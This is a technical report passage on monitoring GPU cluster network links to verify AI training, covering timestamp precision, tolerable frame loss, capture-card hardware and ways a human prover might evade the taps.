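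The verifier can often read the headers instead of relying on precise timing. If A sends to B, B to C and C back to A, the addresses reveal the ring. Timing becomes important when the record contains only byte counts, or when the prover has disguised the addresses. The verifier could then look for irregularities that travel round the ring, since a delay at one GPU holds up the next one shortly afterwards.

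The order in which GPUs start a collective operation does not reveal their order in the ring. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) explains that participants enter the same collective at different times. A GPU may have to wait for its host processor to launch the operation, or for an earlier computation to finish. Even perfectly synchronised taps would record these staggered starts.

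Ordinary server clocks are not accurate enough to order ring steps. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the error of the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a common way to set computer clocks over a network, at 0.5 to 2 milliseconds. To calculate how often events appear in the wrong order, it assumes that the difference between two clocks has a standard deviation of 707 microseconds. With that random error and no constant offset, two events 313 microseconds apart would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time.

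Some operators also need accurate ordering to trace failures. One stalled GPU blocks its neighbours, which block theirs, until a machine several hops away reports a timeout. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) argues that finding the original stall depends on accurate global time. A verifier has an easier task because it only needs to establish that the group is training, not which member stalled.

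### Are nanoseconds ever necessary?

Cankaya lists capture cards with nanosecond timestamps, which are widely used to monitor financial trading. His requirements for a verification tap include correct timestamps but do not specify a precision. The main argument for nanosecond precision is that large RoCEv2 frames can arrive 84 nanoseconds apart at 400 Gb/s, so a less precise clock gives several frames the same timestamp or puts them in the wrong order.

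Each RoCEv2 frame carries a sequence number that gives its order within a connection. The number is 24 bits long, so it starts again after about 16.8 million frames. At one frame every 84 nanoseconds, that takes 1.4 seconds, so a timestamp accurate to half a second is enough to tell one pass through the numbers from the next.

Sequence numbers can also recover the order in which frames were sent when timestamps cannot. Khashab and colleagues describe network cards that divide an 800 Gb/s connection among four separate 200 Gb/s networks and choose a path for each frame individually. Switches then make further routing choices, and frames often arrive out of order. Even a nanosecond timestamp would record only the order of arrival, so the verifier needs the sequence numbers to reconstruct the original order.

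Packet sequence numbers do not order frames from different connections, although a capture device can do that on a single link by numbering frames as they arrive. The prover's own equipment also generates the sequence numbers, so the prover could falsify them. False sequence numbers would disrupt an ordinary RoCEv2 transfer, but a prover who controls both ends could use a modified protocol that ignores them.

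Matching one frame at two taps requires more precise timing if the verifier can compare only timestamps. When frames are 84 nanoseconds apart and the delay between the taps is fixed and known, the two clocks must agree to within about 42 nanoseconds. If the comparison could be off by up to a microsecond in either direction, about two dozen frames would be candidates, and the verifier could tell them apart by their headers or digests.

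A switch between the taps makes the delay vary, so matching frames by time alone is impractical. In NVIDIA's tests on loaded conventional Ethernet, the 99th-percentile latency was about 13 microseconds for a typical pair of GPUs and up to 22 for others. More than a hundred large frames could pass during that nine-microsecond difference. Better clocks would measure the delay more accurately but would not make it predictable for a particular frame.

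Nanosecond timestamps would be more useful for finding messages hidden in the timing of frames, which is a separate problem from recognising training. Cankaya includes timing among the ways a prover might smuggle information through a tapped link. If the prover encoded data by making some gaps between frames slightly longer than others, the verifier would need timestamps finer than those differences.

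### The requirement for each task

The table assumes a 400 Gb/s link and the earlier 64-GPU example, and all its permitted errors are calculated. At 800 Gb/s, the intervals for ring steps, pieces and frames would be half as long, and the permitted errors would shrink with them.

| Task | Interval to resolve | Permitted timing error | Must clocks at different taps agree? | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
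| Tell sustained training from light inference by volume | About a minute (chosen) | About 1 s | Only to about 1 s | None for volume alone |
| Find the training step | 0.67 to 30 s (reported by operators and vendors) | About 50 ms for the shortest step; a few ms for bursts inside it | No | Liu and colleagues used one-second samples; Jiang and colleagues reached 0.3% timeline error with unstated timestamp precision |
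| Identify ring steps in a collective | 313 µs (calculated) | About 20 µs | No | None for detecting training |
| Find the order of a ring from timing | 313 µs (calculated) | Tens of µs, including constant offset | Yes | None |
| Follow the pieces NCCL sends | About 10 µs (calculated; Khashab and colleagues report messages of similar duration) | Below 1 µs | Only when comparing links | Microsecond histograms, used to find faults |
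| Match one frame at two taps | 84 ns (calculated) | About 40 ns between the two clocks by time alone; about 1 µs with headers or digests | Yes | None |

The evidence is strongest for the training step, whose repeating pattern production systems have detected in coarse records. The requirements for timing below a millisecond are based on arithmetic and on measurements made for other purposes.

None of these studies measured how detection accuracy changes as timestamp error increases. *Accurate Distributed Tracing* comes closest, but it calculates how often events would appear in the wrong order and does not test a training detector. It also describes its protocol results as illustrative, because they come from hypothetical clusters. A fairly simple experiment would be to take recorded traffic from known training and inference jobs, add random errors and constant offsets of increasing size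 to the timestamps, and run the same detector each time. Until someone does this, it is best to treat the permitted errors in the table as estimates and design with some margin.

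## How much captured data can be lost before detection fails?

A verifier can lose 99% of the frames and still reliably tell how busy a link was or whether its traffic repeats, as long as the losses are random. The pattern of the losses can matter as much as their number. To match the digest of a large tensor (an array of numbers, such as a set of gradients), the verifier needs every frame that carries it, which in practice means a loss rate below one in a million.

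### Volume and rhythm

Suppose a recorder keeps each frame with probability *q*, independently of the others. The verifier estimates how many frames crossed the link by dividing the number recorded by *q*. If *N* frames crossed, the typical relative error of this estimate is

√((1 − *q*)/(*qN*))

The all-reduce in the worked example puts about 480,000 frames on a link. If a recorder loses 1% of them, the error in the estimated frame count is only 0.015%. If it captures just 1%, or about 4,800 frames, the error is 1.4%. If it captures one frame in 10,000, or 48 frames, the error is 14%. The error in the estimated byte count is the same when all frames are the same size, and somewhat larger when sizes vary.

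The formula assumes that the verifier knows *q*. This is true of deliberate sampling, but accidental loss has to be measured. Without a correction, a recorder that loses 1% of frames gives a count 1% too low, which would hardly hide an exchange of gigabytes.

Random loss does little harm to a rhythm because the remaining frames keep their original timing. However, it raises the background caused by random scatter from 0.14% with the full burst to 1.4% when only 1% of the frames remain. A ring-step rhythm at 13% of full strength would still be clear at that level. With only 48 frames, the background reaches 14%, which is too high to detect the rhythm in a single burst, so the verifier would have to combine many bursts.

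Experiments on ordinary networks provide evidence of this tolerance. *Impact of Packet Sampling on Link Dimensioning* tested three ways of sampling frames to estimate how much capacity a link needs, which depends on how much its traffic varies. Once corrected for the variation that sampling adds, the estimates could remain accurate even at very short timescales, depending on the sampling rate and the load. *High Speed Elephant Flow Detection Under Partial Information* (2017) replayed 120 GB of traffic from a company's local network and found that a 5% sample was enough to detect the largest flows without error.

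Large flows are easy to find because the chance that a sampled frame belongs to a given flow is proportional to the flow's size, but a recorder can miss short flows entirely. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) explains that a recorder that keeps half of all frames will capture nothing from a quarter of two-frame flows. NCCL's readiness notices and completion signals are about this short, so a verifier who uses them to find where transfers begin and end needs a far more complete record than one who only measures volume.

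Sampling can also split a long flow in two. Monitoring software usually closes a flow's record when no frame has arrived for some time, and sampling lengthens the gaps between frames. A presentation at RIPE 76, a meeting of network operators, lists this among the causes of error in classifying sampled traffic. It could affect the method of Jiang and colleagues, who find training steps from the gaps between flows. But sampling one frame in 10,000 during a full-speed burst leaves an average gap of 0.84 milliseconds, far shorter than a training step of several seconds. That gap is still longer than a 313-microsecond ring step, so most ring steps would contain no sampled frame.

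These estimates depend on choosing frames at random. CERN openlab warns that keeping every *k*-th frame can bias the results when the traffic has a related period, and training traffic is highly periodic. For example, a 512 KiB piece of an NCCL transfer fills 128 frames, and a completion signal might add one more. On a link with a single such stream, a recorder that kept every 129th frame would record either every completion signal or none.

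The most direct measurements of how much loss a traffic classifier can tolerate come from work on virtual private networks. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) describes a detector that examines the first hundred data packets of a connection for telltale codes and packet sizes. In tests with 1% to 80% simulated random packet loss, performance did not noticeably change until loss passed 10%. Beyond that, the detector missed connections but did not wrongly flag others. Censors tend to prefer missed connections to false alarms, but a treaty verifier would miss violations.

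### Matching digests

If a recorder loses each frame independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* frames of a transfer survive is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

A 1 GB tensor fills about 244,000 frames with 4,096 bytes of payload each. At a loss rate of one frame in a million, the recorder captures the whole tensor 78% of the time, which falls to 9% at one in 100,000. To capture 99% of such tensors whole, the recorder could lose no more than one frame in 24 million.

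The verifier can reduce the effect of lost data by computing digests over smaller units. The table shows the chance that one unit survives, and how much storage the 16-byte digests for 1 GB of data need.

| Data covered by one digest | Frames | Intact at 1 in 1,000,000 lost | Intact at 1 in 100,000 lost | Intact at 1 in 1,000 lost | Digests for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 1 GB tensor | 244,000 | 78% | 9% | almost never | 16 bytes |
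| 15.6 MB ring segment | 3,800 | 99.6% | 96% | 2% | 1 KB |
| 512 KiB piece | 128 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 88% | 31 KB |
| One frame | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 3.9 MB |

With one digest per frame and one frame in 100,000 lost, a 1 GB tensor would be missing two or three digests on average. The verifier could still check all the other frames, and the prover could misrepresent only about 10 KB of the data. Storing a digest for every frame takes more space, but the digests total 3.9 MB, only 0.4% of the data.

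If frame digests cover the headers, the prover could not reproduce them later, because Cankaya notes that operators do not usually keep protocol headers for long. The recorder would have to hash only the payload or store the headers too, which he estimates would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

Intrusion detection offers a measured parallel. Leblond (2018), in *Suricata and XDP*, deleted random packets from 445 MB of recorded traffic and ran the result through Suricata, an open-source program that looks for attacks and can extract files from network traffic. He repeated the test three times at each loss rate. Suricata missed 10% of its alerts at 3% loss and half of them at 25%. File extraction was much more fragile, with 10% of files failing at 0.4% loss and half at 5.5%. Napatech's *The Effect of Packet Loss on an IDS Deployment* gives the reason: one missing packet is usually enough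 to make the extraction fail. (Napatech, which sells capture cards, misprints the 0.4% as 4%.)

Leblond's extraction results fit the formula if his files were small. A 10% failure rate at 0.4% loss corresponds to files of about 26 packets, and a 50% failure rate at 5.5% loss to files of about 12, so the traffic probably contained files of different sizes. A 1 GB tensor has roughly ten thousand times as many frames as these files had packets, so capturing it intact requires a much lower loss rate.

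### Where the losses fall

Random loss is the mildest kind. It can occur when faint light on the monitor leg makes the occasional frame unreadable.

When frames arrive faster than the capture device can process them, its buffer fills up and overflows. The device then loses frames at the peaks of bursts, where the traffic is most informative. Suppose that in one minute a link carries 100 GB of steady inference traffic and one all-reduce of 1.97 GB. The capture device handles 40 GB a second and has almost no buffer, so it keeps up with the inference traffic but loses a fifth of the all-reduce, which arrives at 50 GB a second. The average loss over the minute is below 0.4%. Random loss at that rate would remove about 1,900 of the all-reduce's 480,000 frames, but the overflow removes 96,000.

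The verifier would still see when the burst began and ended, so it could still measure the timing of the training steps. But the burst would look a fifth smaller than it was, so comparing it with the amount of data the declared model should send would give the wrong result. Losses can also create false patterns. If the device empties its buffer in batches, it may drop a run of frames, recover and drop another, and a detector could mistake the resulting gaps for pauses between messages. A device that stalls completely under load might record the quiet periods and miss the bursts.

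Smith, Hammell and colleagues (2016), in *A Theoretical Exploration of the Impact of Packet Loss*, removed between 0 and 100% of the packets from four datasets and counted the alerts that another intrusion detector, Snort, then missed. They also concluded that the effect of packet loss on detection depends on the distribution of the losses and the make-up of the traffic, not just the average loss rate.

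Lost frames can spoil fewer tensors when they are clustered. At an average loss of one frame in 100,000, independent losses would spoil 91% of 1 GB tensors. If the same number of losses came in runs of a thousand at random moments, they would spoil only about 0.2%, because most tensors would lose no frames. Overflow losses don't come at random moments, because large tensors cause the bursts that overload the device. A prover could also cause an overflow on purpose.

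Truncation keeps only the beginning of each frame. Volume and rhythm can still be measured, because the headers normally include the original length and the timestamp is unaffected. The digest survives only if the device computes it before cutting the frame. The verifier also has to check that the remaining bytes include all the necessary headers. In a RoCEv2 frame with IPv4 addresses and no extra tags, the sequence number ends within the first 54 bytes, so a 64-byte record includes it. With IPv6, the headers are 20 bytes longer, and the sequence number falls outside the 64-byte record.

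During an outage, the recorder captures nothing. A one-minute outage in a week would miss about 20 of the 205,000 steps in a training run with a 2.95-second step, which makes no practical difference to detecting the run. It matters much more to the claim that nothing else used the link, because 3 TB could have crossed it in each direction during that minute. Regular outages can also add a false periodic pattern to the data. For example, a recorder that pauses briefly every second to write to disk would add a pattern that repeats every second to the data from every link it monitors.

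### Finding the gaps

Capture software usually counts the frames it drops, but it can understate its losses. An example on the *Statistics* page of Suricata's manual shows 78,093 packets dropped out of about 452 million, which the software reports as 0.0% although the true figure is 0.017%. At that rate, a 1 GB tensor would lose 42 frames on average and practically never be captured whole. According to the manual, this counter covers only drops in the operating system's kernel, and the network card may have dropped more.

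RoCEv2 sequence numbers allow a separate check for lost frames. If the record of a connection contains frames 1,000 and 1,004 but nothing between them, three frames are missing. The verifier can use such gaps to estimate the loss rate and see whether losses cluster in bursts. Gaps don't reveal frames missing from the end of a connection, or a connection that the recorder missed entirely. The numbers also restart after 16.8 million frames, so after a long outage the verifier can't tell whether a few frames are missing or a few plus another 16.8 million, which would hold 69 GB of data.

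A gap in the sequence numbers can come from a loss on the live network or in the capture device. If the network lost the frame, the missing number appears later in a retransmission. If the capture device lost it, acknowledgements captured from the other direction of the link move past the missing number without a retransmission. The verifier therefore needs to capture both directions, and has to wait briefly before counting a frame as lost because frames can arrive out of order.

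Network monitoring programs apply similar reasoning to TCP, the protocol that carries most ordinary internet traffic. Active Countermeasures' *Packet Loss, or “Why Is My Sniffer Dropping Packets?”* describes how one program, Zeek, catches losses that drop counters miss by estimating loss from gaps in TCP conversations. Zeek reports the result every 15 minutes, and averaging over that long would hide a 40-millisecond overflow.

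The cause of a gap can still be unclear. In a forum discussion, *Asymmetric Traffic within Suricata*, a user found acknowledgements for data that was missing from the record, but needed an earlier copy of the traffic to tell whether Suricata or something upstream had dropped it. According to Suricata's documentation, bad checksums and memory shortages can also raise its count of gaps.

Retransmissions can inflate the count. Many RoCEv2 network cards resend a lost frame along with every frame sent after it. If notice of the loss takes 20 microseconds to reach the sender, the sender has already transmitted another megabyte at 400 Gb/s, so one lost frame can lead to about 240 repeats. A verifier measuring the load on the link should count every frame. To compare the traffic with a declared model, the verifier should count each sequence number only once per cycle of the numbering, or repeats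 caused by congestion could make an accurately declared training run look too large. When the recorder misses a frame but captures its repeat, the contents are complete but the timestamp is late.

When a network spreads one connection over several paths, the record from any one path normally has gaps, so the verifier has to merge the records from all the paths before looking for losses.

A capture device can avoid some of these difficulties by numbering every frame on arrival, before it enters a buffer. Any gap in those numbers means the device itself lost frames, whatever the prover wrote in the headers. This doesn't cover frames that the optical receiver could not read.

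### Sampling on purpose

A verifier who can't record everything does better to choose which traffic to skip than to let an overloaded device drop packets. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* did this when it ran its detector on a real internet provider's traffic. The monitoring server could not keep up with two interfaces totalling 20 Gb/s, so it examined only 12.5% of flows, which kept packet loss under 3%. It selected flows by address pair, so it kept or discarded both directions of a flow together.

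Keeping whole flows is important when the verifier wants to check contents. A sampler that picked one frame in 10,000 would almost certainly catch part of every 1 GB tensor, and those frames would be good evidence of volume. But it would almost never capture a complete tensor to match against a digest. To do that, it has to select whole transfers, or at least whole units with their own digests.

If the verifier examines a fraction *q* of all transfers at random, the chance of catching at least one of *k* forbidden transfers is

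1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

Cankaya considers sampling 0.01% of the traffic between accelerators. If that meant examining one whole transfer in 10,000, the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden transfer after about 30,000 of them. A GPU that performs one all-reduce every 2.95 seconds takes about a day to reach that number. A run on 8,192 GPUs reaches it in four steps, or 12 seconds, if the verifier samples all their links.

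To detect a forbidden transfer, the verifier must recognise it as well as capture it. If the verifier identifies only half of the forbidden transfers it examines, the effective sampling rate is halved and reaching the same confidence requires 60,000 transfers.

The formula also assumes that the sampler selects each transfer independently. A sampler that switches on for a minute at a time either catches or misses every transfer in that minute. At 20 all-reduces a minute on one link, 30,000 transfers fill 1,500 minutes. If the sampler picks each minute with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance of catching at least one transfer drops from 95% to 14%.

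Finally, the prover must not be able to predict which traffic will be sampled. Cankaya's case for sampling such a small share of the traffic depends on this. A prover who knows when a link will be sampled can send forbidden transfers at other times, and the sampler will catch none of them, however many there are.

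## How does a capture card move every frame from the fibre into memory?

A capture card turns the light from a tap's monitor leg back into frames and writes them to a host computer's memory. Each frame passes through about ten stages on the way, and the card can lose it at any of them, so every stage has to keep up with the link.

### From light to frames

A 400 Gb/s link usually has four lanes in each direction, each carrying about 100 Gb/s. In one common format, 400GBASE-DR4, every lane has its own fibre, so tapping one direction takes four splitters. The laser on each lane switches among four brightness levels about 53 billion times a second. This scheme, called PAM4, sends two bits per symbol, but its levels are closer together than in on-off signalling, so less noise is needed to cause an error. The receiver converts the light to a voltage, undoes some of the distortion (equalisation)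 and decides which level the laser sent.

Most of the later stages can run on an FPGA, a chip whose owner can reconfigure its digital circuits after manufacture. Not every FPGA can read these lanes directly. *A Scalable Two-Stage Back-End Architecture for 400GbE Data Acquisition Systems* (2026) gives 106 Gb/s as the lane rate of current 400 and 800 Gb/s switches and 112 Gb/s as the limit of high-end FPGA transceivers. Its design uses a mid-range Kintex UltraScale+, which builds a 100 Gb/s port from four slower two-level lanes, and a second chip that combines several ports into one 400 Gb/s stream. Cankaya bases his cost estimate for taps on an FPGA from the same family. He calculates that parsing and hashing 400 Gb/s would take less than a quarter of its logic, but the chip would probably need a converter in front of it to receive the signal.

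Next, the receiver has to line up the lanes. Ethernet spreads the data across the lanes in small pieces, so even a 64-byte frame has parts on every lane. The sender inserts markers about every 105 microseconds, and the receiver uses them to put the lanes in order and cancel small differences in arrival time. If one lane fails, the whole record fails. A receiver that loses alignment has to wait for new markers, and about 1,250 large frames can pass between sets of markers.

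Forward error correction then repairs wrong bits. At 400 Gb/s, the sender packs the data into codewords of 544 ten-bit symbols, 30 of which are check symbols. The receiver can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in a codeword. If 16 or more are wrong, it normally marks the codeword's data as bad, along with the data in a second codeword interleaved with the first. Together they cover 1,280 bytes, so one failure destroys one or two large frames, or about 16 of the smallest.

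This makes the loss rate extremely sensitive to the error rate. The table assumes independent bit errors and a 4,096-byte payload in each frame.

| Wrong bits before correction | Codewords that fail | Large frames lost | 1 GB tensors captured whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 in 10,000 | About 1 in a trillion | 1 in 140 billion | Practically all |
| 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 36 million | 1 in 4 million | 96% |
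| 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 800 | Practically none |

The top row is roughly the error rate that engineers design these links to tolerate. If the receiver's electronic noise is the main problem, a 12% drop in light is enough to move a link from the top row to the bottom.

The monitor leg has little light to spare. Cankaya's figures for a typical 400GBASE-DR4 transmitter imply that a 10% tap delivers 100 to 200 microwatts per lane and a 5% tap delivers 50 to 100. The best receiver he found with an ordinary photodiode needs 107 microwatts, and one without equalisation needs about 250. Avalanche photodiodes, which multiply the current the light produces, need about 62 microwatts in transceivers already on sale, so they would work with a 10% tap and across most of the 5% tap's range. For lanes of about 200 Gb/s, which 1.6 Tb/s links use, the best ordinary photodiode receiver needs 331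 microwatts, and Cankaya expects the monitor leg to need amplification. He compiled these figures from datasheets and laboratory papers, and lists as unresolved whether splitters work within real link budgets.

The monitor leg can fail while the live link runs without errors, because the live link's receiver still gets at least nine-tenths of the light. The prover could exploit this by turning down its lasers slightly, which would leave its own link enough margin to keep working but might drop the verifier's receiver to the bottom row of the table. Receivers normally count the symbols they correct, so the verifier can watch for rising errors before it loses any frames. A received-power reading would help show whether a dimmer signal is the cause.

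Finally, the card finds where each frame begins and ends and recalculates its checksum. An ordinary network card discards frames with a wrong checksum or an illegal length before they reach software. A capture card for verification has to keep and flag them. Otherwise, a prover who controls both ends of a link could modify its own equipment to accept faulty frames and use them to send undeclared data that the verifier would never see. The card also timestamps each frame at this point, before any queue can delay it.

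### Three frames in every clock cycle

Up to 595 million frames a second enter the main part of the FPGA, whose clock is much slower. *Multi Buses* (Kekely, Cabal and colleagues, 2020) states that complex FPGA logic rarely runs above 500 MHz. Kondys's *Network Development Kit (NDK)* (2025) describes an FPGA platform from CESNET, the Czech academic network, that handles 400 Gb/s at about 200 MHz. At that clock speed, the chip has to take in three minimum-size frames per cycle.

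The chip moves data over a bus, a bundle of parallel wires. CESNET's bus has 2,048 wires, so it carries 256 bytes per clock cycle. At 196 MHz, that is 50 GB a second, which matches the 400 Gb/s link.

If only one frame can start in each cycle, the bus needs a 596 MHz clock to keep up with the smallest frames, however wide it is. Kekely and colleagues instead divide the 256-byte bus into four 64-byte regions and allow one frame to start in each. Up to four frames can then share a cycle, so a 196 MHz clock is enough.

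A 65-byte frame is one byte longer than a region, so 63 bytes of the next region would be wasted if the following frame had to start in a new one. The design lets the following frame start at the next multiple of eight bytes, which wastes at most seven. The card has already removed the 20 bytes of preamble and gap sent with each frame on the link, which saves more space than the padding uses. With stricter rules about where frames can start, the same bus would need to run at 284 MHz. A card with a poor bus design might therefore pass a test with 64-byte frames and still lose 65-byte ones, so a verifier should test many sizes.

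Each region has its own copy of the processing logic, and each copy works like an assembly line. A frame moves forward one stage with every clock tick while new frames enter behind it. A frame can spend much longer than 1.68 nanoseconds in the chip, as long as the line never stops.

Some tasks are harder to divide because they depend on the preceding frames. If three frames arrive in the same cycle, the third one's number depends on how many came before it. Kekely and colleagues built a circuit that numbers up to four frames per cycle, and their design software estimated that it could run at about 1.5 GHz, far faster than needed. Such a circuit could supply the arrival numbers that reveal losses inside the card. The 16-bit numbers in their example would repeat after 110 microseconds at the worst-case frame rate, so a verifier would want longer ones. Their 64-bit frame counter was also fast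 enough.

These wide designs take up a lot of the chip. The FETA project's 400 Gb/s monitoring probe, built on CESNET's platform, used 66% of a large FPGA's logic, according to the project's *Results and deployment*. The packet-processing functions took up 23%, and much of the rest went to the platform, especially the part that transfers data to the host. A version with two 100 Gb/s ports used slightly less than half as much logic. If another doubling of speed doubled the logic again, an 800 Gb/s probe would need about 130% of the same chip.

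### Reading and trimming frames

Next, a parser finds the useful fields in the headers. In a follow-up talk, Kondys explains that CESNET's parser is a chain of small analysers, one for each protocol. The Ethernet analyser works out which protocol comes next and where its header starts, then passes this to the next analyser, and so on. Each analyser handles at most one frame per clock cycle, so the FPGA needs several working in parallel. *Configurable FPGA Packet Parser for Terabit Networks with Guaranteed Wire-Speed Throughput* (Cabal, Benáček and colleagues, 2018) reports parsers that can process more than 2 billion frames a second, over three times the worst-case frame rate at 400 Gb/s.

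*A Hybrid FPGA-P4 Architecture for 400G Line-Rate Packet Processing* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, in which a programmable switch strips off the headers and sends them to the FPGA in groups of up to four. Full groups would arrive at most 149 million times a second, so the FPGA could take one per clock cycle. The switch would have to timestamp each frame before grouping it, or the individual arrival times would be lost. The design is a work in progress, and the preliminary test checked the accuracy of a traffic statistic, not whether the system lost frames at full rate.

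A parser cannot interpret a protocol its designers did not plan for, such as a new transport protocol for AI traffic. When a frame uses such a protocol, the card should save the beginning of the frame and mark it as unrecognised. If the card drops unrecognised frames instead, the prover can hide traffic by changing its format.

Filters raise the same issue because they discard traffic on purpose. They can be useful in a targeted investigation, but a prover who knows the rules can disguise forbidden traffic as the kind the filter discards. Filters also hold fewer rules as links get faster. DYNANIC advertises room for 10,000 flexible rules at 100 Gb/s on one card but only 3,000 at 400 Gb/s.

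Slicing is safer for a verifier because it shortens every frame without removing any from the record. With 4,096-byte payloads, a full 400 Gb/s link carries about 12 million RoCEv2 frames a second. If the card keeps 64 bytes of each, it passes on 0.77 GB a second instead of 50. The FETA project's *HW Acceleration* gives a smaller reduction for general network traffic, from 400 Gb/s to about 40, because those packets are shorter.

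FETA combines packets into flow records, which reduces the data by another factor of 40. That would suit a verifier who only wants to find training steps, but a single record for a whole all-reduce would not show its ring steps.

With minimum-size frames, though, 64-byte records would still add up to 38 GB a second for one direction of the link. A 32-byte record could halve this by holding only a RoCEv2 frame's IPv4 addresses, source port, connection number, sequence number, length and timestamp, with no digest.

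### Crossing into the host

The card has to hold frames briefly before sending them to the host. It keeps some in fast memory on the FPGA and, if it needs more room, others in separate memory chips. These chips have to be fast as well as large, since the card writes each frame and then reads it back. Buffering one direction of a full 400 Gb/s link this way takes 100 GB of memory traffic a second. CESNET says the 400 Gb/s card it developed with the French company Reflex CES has two slots for up to 32 GB of DDR4 memory each. A DDR4 module typically moves up to about 25 GB a second, so two would manage only half the required rate if every frame went through them. Achronix, which makes FPGAs, told SemiWiki that its 400 Gb/s design needed eight channels of a faster memory type.

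Memory chips also pause regularly to refresh their contents. FETA found that looking up a flow in external memory usually took under a microsecond but occasionally two. In two microseconds, another 100 KB can arrive, which the FPGA has to store somewhere else.

The card writes frames directly into the host's memory using direct memory access (DMA), so the processor doesn't have to copy them. The host sets aside a ring of buffers and gives the card their addresses. The card fills the buffers in order, and the software returns each one when it has finished with it. If the card runs out of free buffers, it can hold new frames in its own memory, but it has to drop frames once that memory is full.

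Kondys (2025) describes two DMA engines for CESNET's platform. The open-source engine delivers a packet in about 1 microsecond but reaches only 100 Gb/s. The other reaches 400 Gb/s, but its design is not public and it takes about 20 microseconds to deliver a packet, during which another megabyte may arrive.

DMA data travels over PCIe, the bus that connects cards to the rest of a computer. A full-width slot with 16 PCIe lanes can carry 63 GB a second each way with PCIe 5.0 and 126 GB with PCIe 6.0 (Liu, Burnett and colleagues, 2024, *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming from FPGAs*). Capture sends almost all its data towards the host, so the capacity in the other direction doesn't help.

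PCIe also adds its own headers. If each PCIe packet carries 256 bytes of data and about 24 bytes of overhead, a PCIe 5.0 slot can deliver about 58 GB a second, which is enough for one direction of a 400 Gb/s link but not for both.

| Link speed | Data, one direction | Data, both directions | PCIe 5.0 slots (one direction / both) | PCIe 6.0 slots (one direction / both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
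| 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 4 / 7 | 2 / 4 |

Using two slots for one card is an established technique. *Live Demonstration of FPGA Based Networking* (Kekely, Spinler and colleagues, 2018) presented a card that delivered 200 Gb/s over two PCIe 3.0 interfaces. The card could send frames directly to either of the server's two processors, which avoided the slower connection between them. CESNET's *Network Development Kit* lists two PCIe 4.0 interfaces as an alternative to one PCIe 5.0 interface at 400 Gb/s.

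If the link carried only large frames, slicing would remove the need for a second slot, since both directions together would produce 1.5 GB a second. In the worst case, 64-byte records for both directions would come to 76 GB a second, too much for one PCIe 5.0 slot. Records of 32 bytes would fit, but only if the card packed several into each PCIe packet, because each packet's overhead would be almost as large as a single record.

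A capture card can also bypass the host. Napatech's *400G SmartNIC N3070X* advertises a 400 Gb/s card with three PCIe 5.0 interfaces, only one of which goes to the host. The card can use another to reach devices such as solid-state drives.

Host memory can be the next bottleneck. The card writes every frame into memory and the software then reads it out, so capturing both directions of a 400 Gb/s link in full takes 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Liu, Burnett and colleagues measured about 130 GB/s on a server with eight memory channels, which was enough to receive one direction, as they needed, but not both. CESNET's *Performance report* warns that the server's processor, memory and PCIe interface can significantly change the throughput of its cards, so a capture test measures the card and the server together.

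### When the host does the work

An ordinary network card receives and checks frames in fixed circuits, then leaves most of the later work to the host. The operating system normally copies each packet and interrupts the processor, which is far too slow at 400 Gb/s. Capture software can bypass the operating system with tools such as DPDK, which give a program direct access to the card's receive queues. Processor cores then poll the queues continuously for new frames.

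A core running at 3.8 GHz has about six clock cycles between minimum-size frames. If 32 cores shared the work perfectly, each would have about 200 cycles per frame, and fetching one piece of data from main memory can take longer than that.

Large frames are much easier to capture. Liu, Burnett and colleagues, who work in radio astronomy, received about 360 Gb/s without loss after start-up using an ordinary card and a single receiving thread. Their packets were 8,192 bytes long, so only about 5.5 million arrived each second, less than 1% of the worst-case rate. The thread also did little more than check a counter and move the data.

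When the software has to do more with each frame, it needs many cores, and the card has to divide the traffic among them. Network cards usually choose a queue for each packet by hashing its addresses and ports. All packets of one connection go to the same queue, so they stay in order. This works well when thousands of small connections share a link, but less well for training, which produces a few very large ones.

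Suppose a GPU's all-reduce uses four connections, the average that Meta reported, and the server has 32 queues, each with its own core. If each connection lands in a different queue, four cores receive 100 Gb/s each and the other 28 are idle. There is an 18% chance that at least two connections share a queue, which leaves even more cores idle. In Amodo Design's tests, the fastest hash function needed 16 threads to keep up with 4,096-byte frames at close to 400 Gb/s, or about 25 Gb/s per thread. At that rate, a server with only four busy cores would lose three-quarters of the traffic.

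Amodo Design avoided this problem in its tests by generating packets with many different addresses, and said it wanted to investigate whether traffic in frontier data centres is this varied. Based on Meta's figures, traffic on a link to a single GPU probably is not, although a link higher in the network would combine traffic from more GPUs.

FETA measured a similar effect with simulated traffic from a research network that carries a few heavy flows. Its software dropped 5.17% of packets when it processed all the traffic itself. When the FPGA kept the records for the heaviest flows, the loss fell to 0.01%.

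A prover could also overload a queue deliberately. The hash function is usually public, and so is the default key that many cards use with it. Unless the verifier changes the key and keeps it secret, the prover can choose port numbers that send every connection to the same core.

An FPGA can instead number the frames and send them to the queues in turn, regardless of connection. Each of 32 cores would then get an equal share of the frames even if the link carried a single connection, and the software could use the numbers to restore the order. The FPGA can also compute digests and slice frames before they reach the host, leaving the processor much less to do.

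### InfiniBand and NVLink

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a separate network standard, instead of Ethernet. The optics are similar at 400 Gb/s, and the network card in Amodo Design's tests supports both. But InfiniBand marks packet boundaries differently and uses its own addresses, so an Ethernet receiver could read the symbols but find no valid frames. An FPGA card would need different receiving circuits and a different parser. The later stages could stay much the same, and the parser could look for the same sequence numbers as in RoCEv2, because RoCEv2's transport header comes from InfiniBand.

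An ordinary InfiniBand card would not work on a monitor leg, even though it supports the format. InfiniBand devices negotiate with each other before they exchange data, and the receiver continually reports its available buffer space to the sender. A device on a monitor leg can only receive data, so it needs a receiver that can join the stream without negotiating or reporting buffer space.

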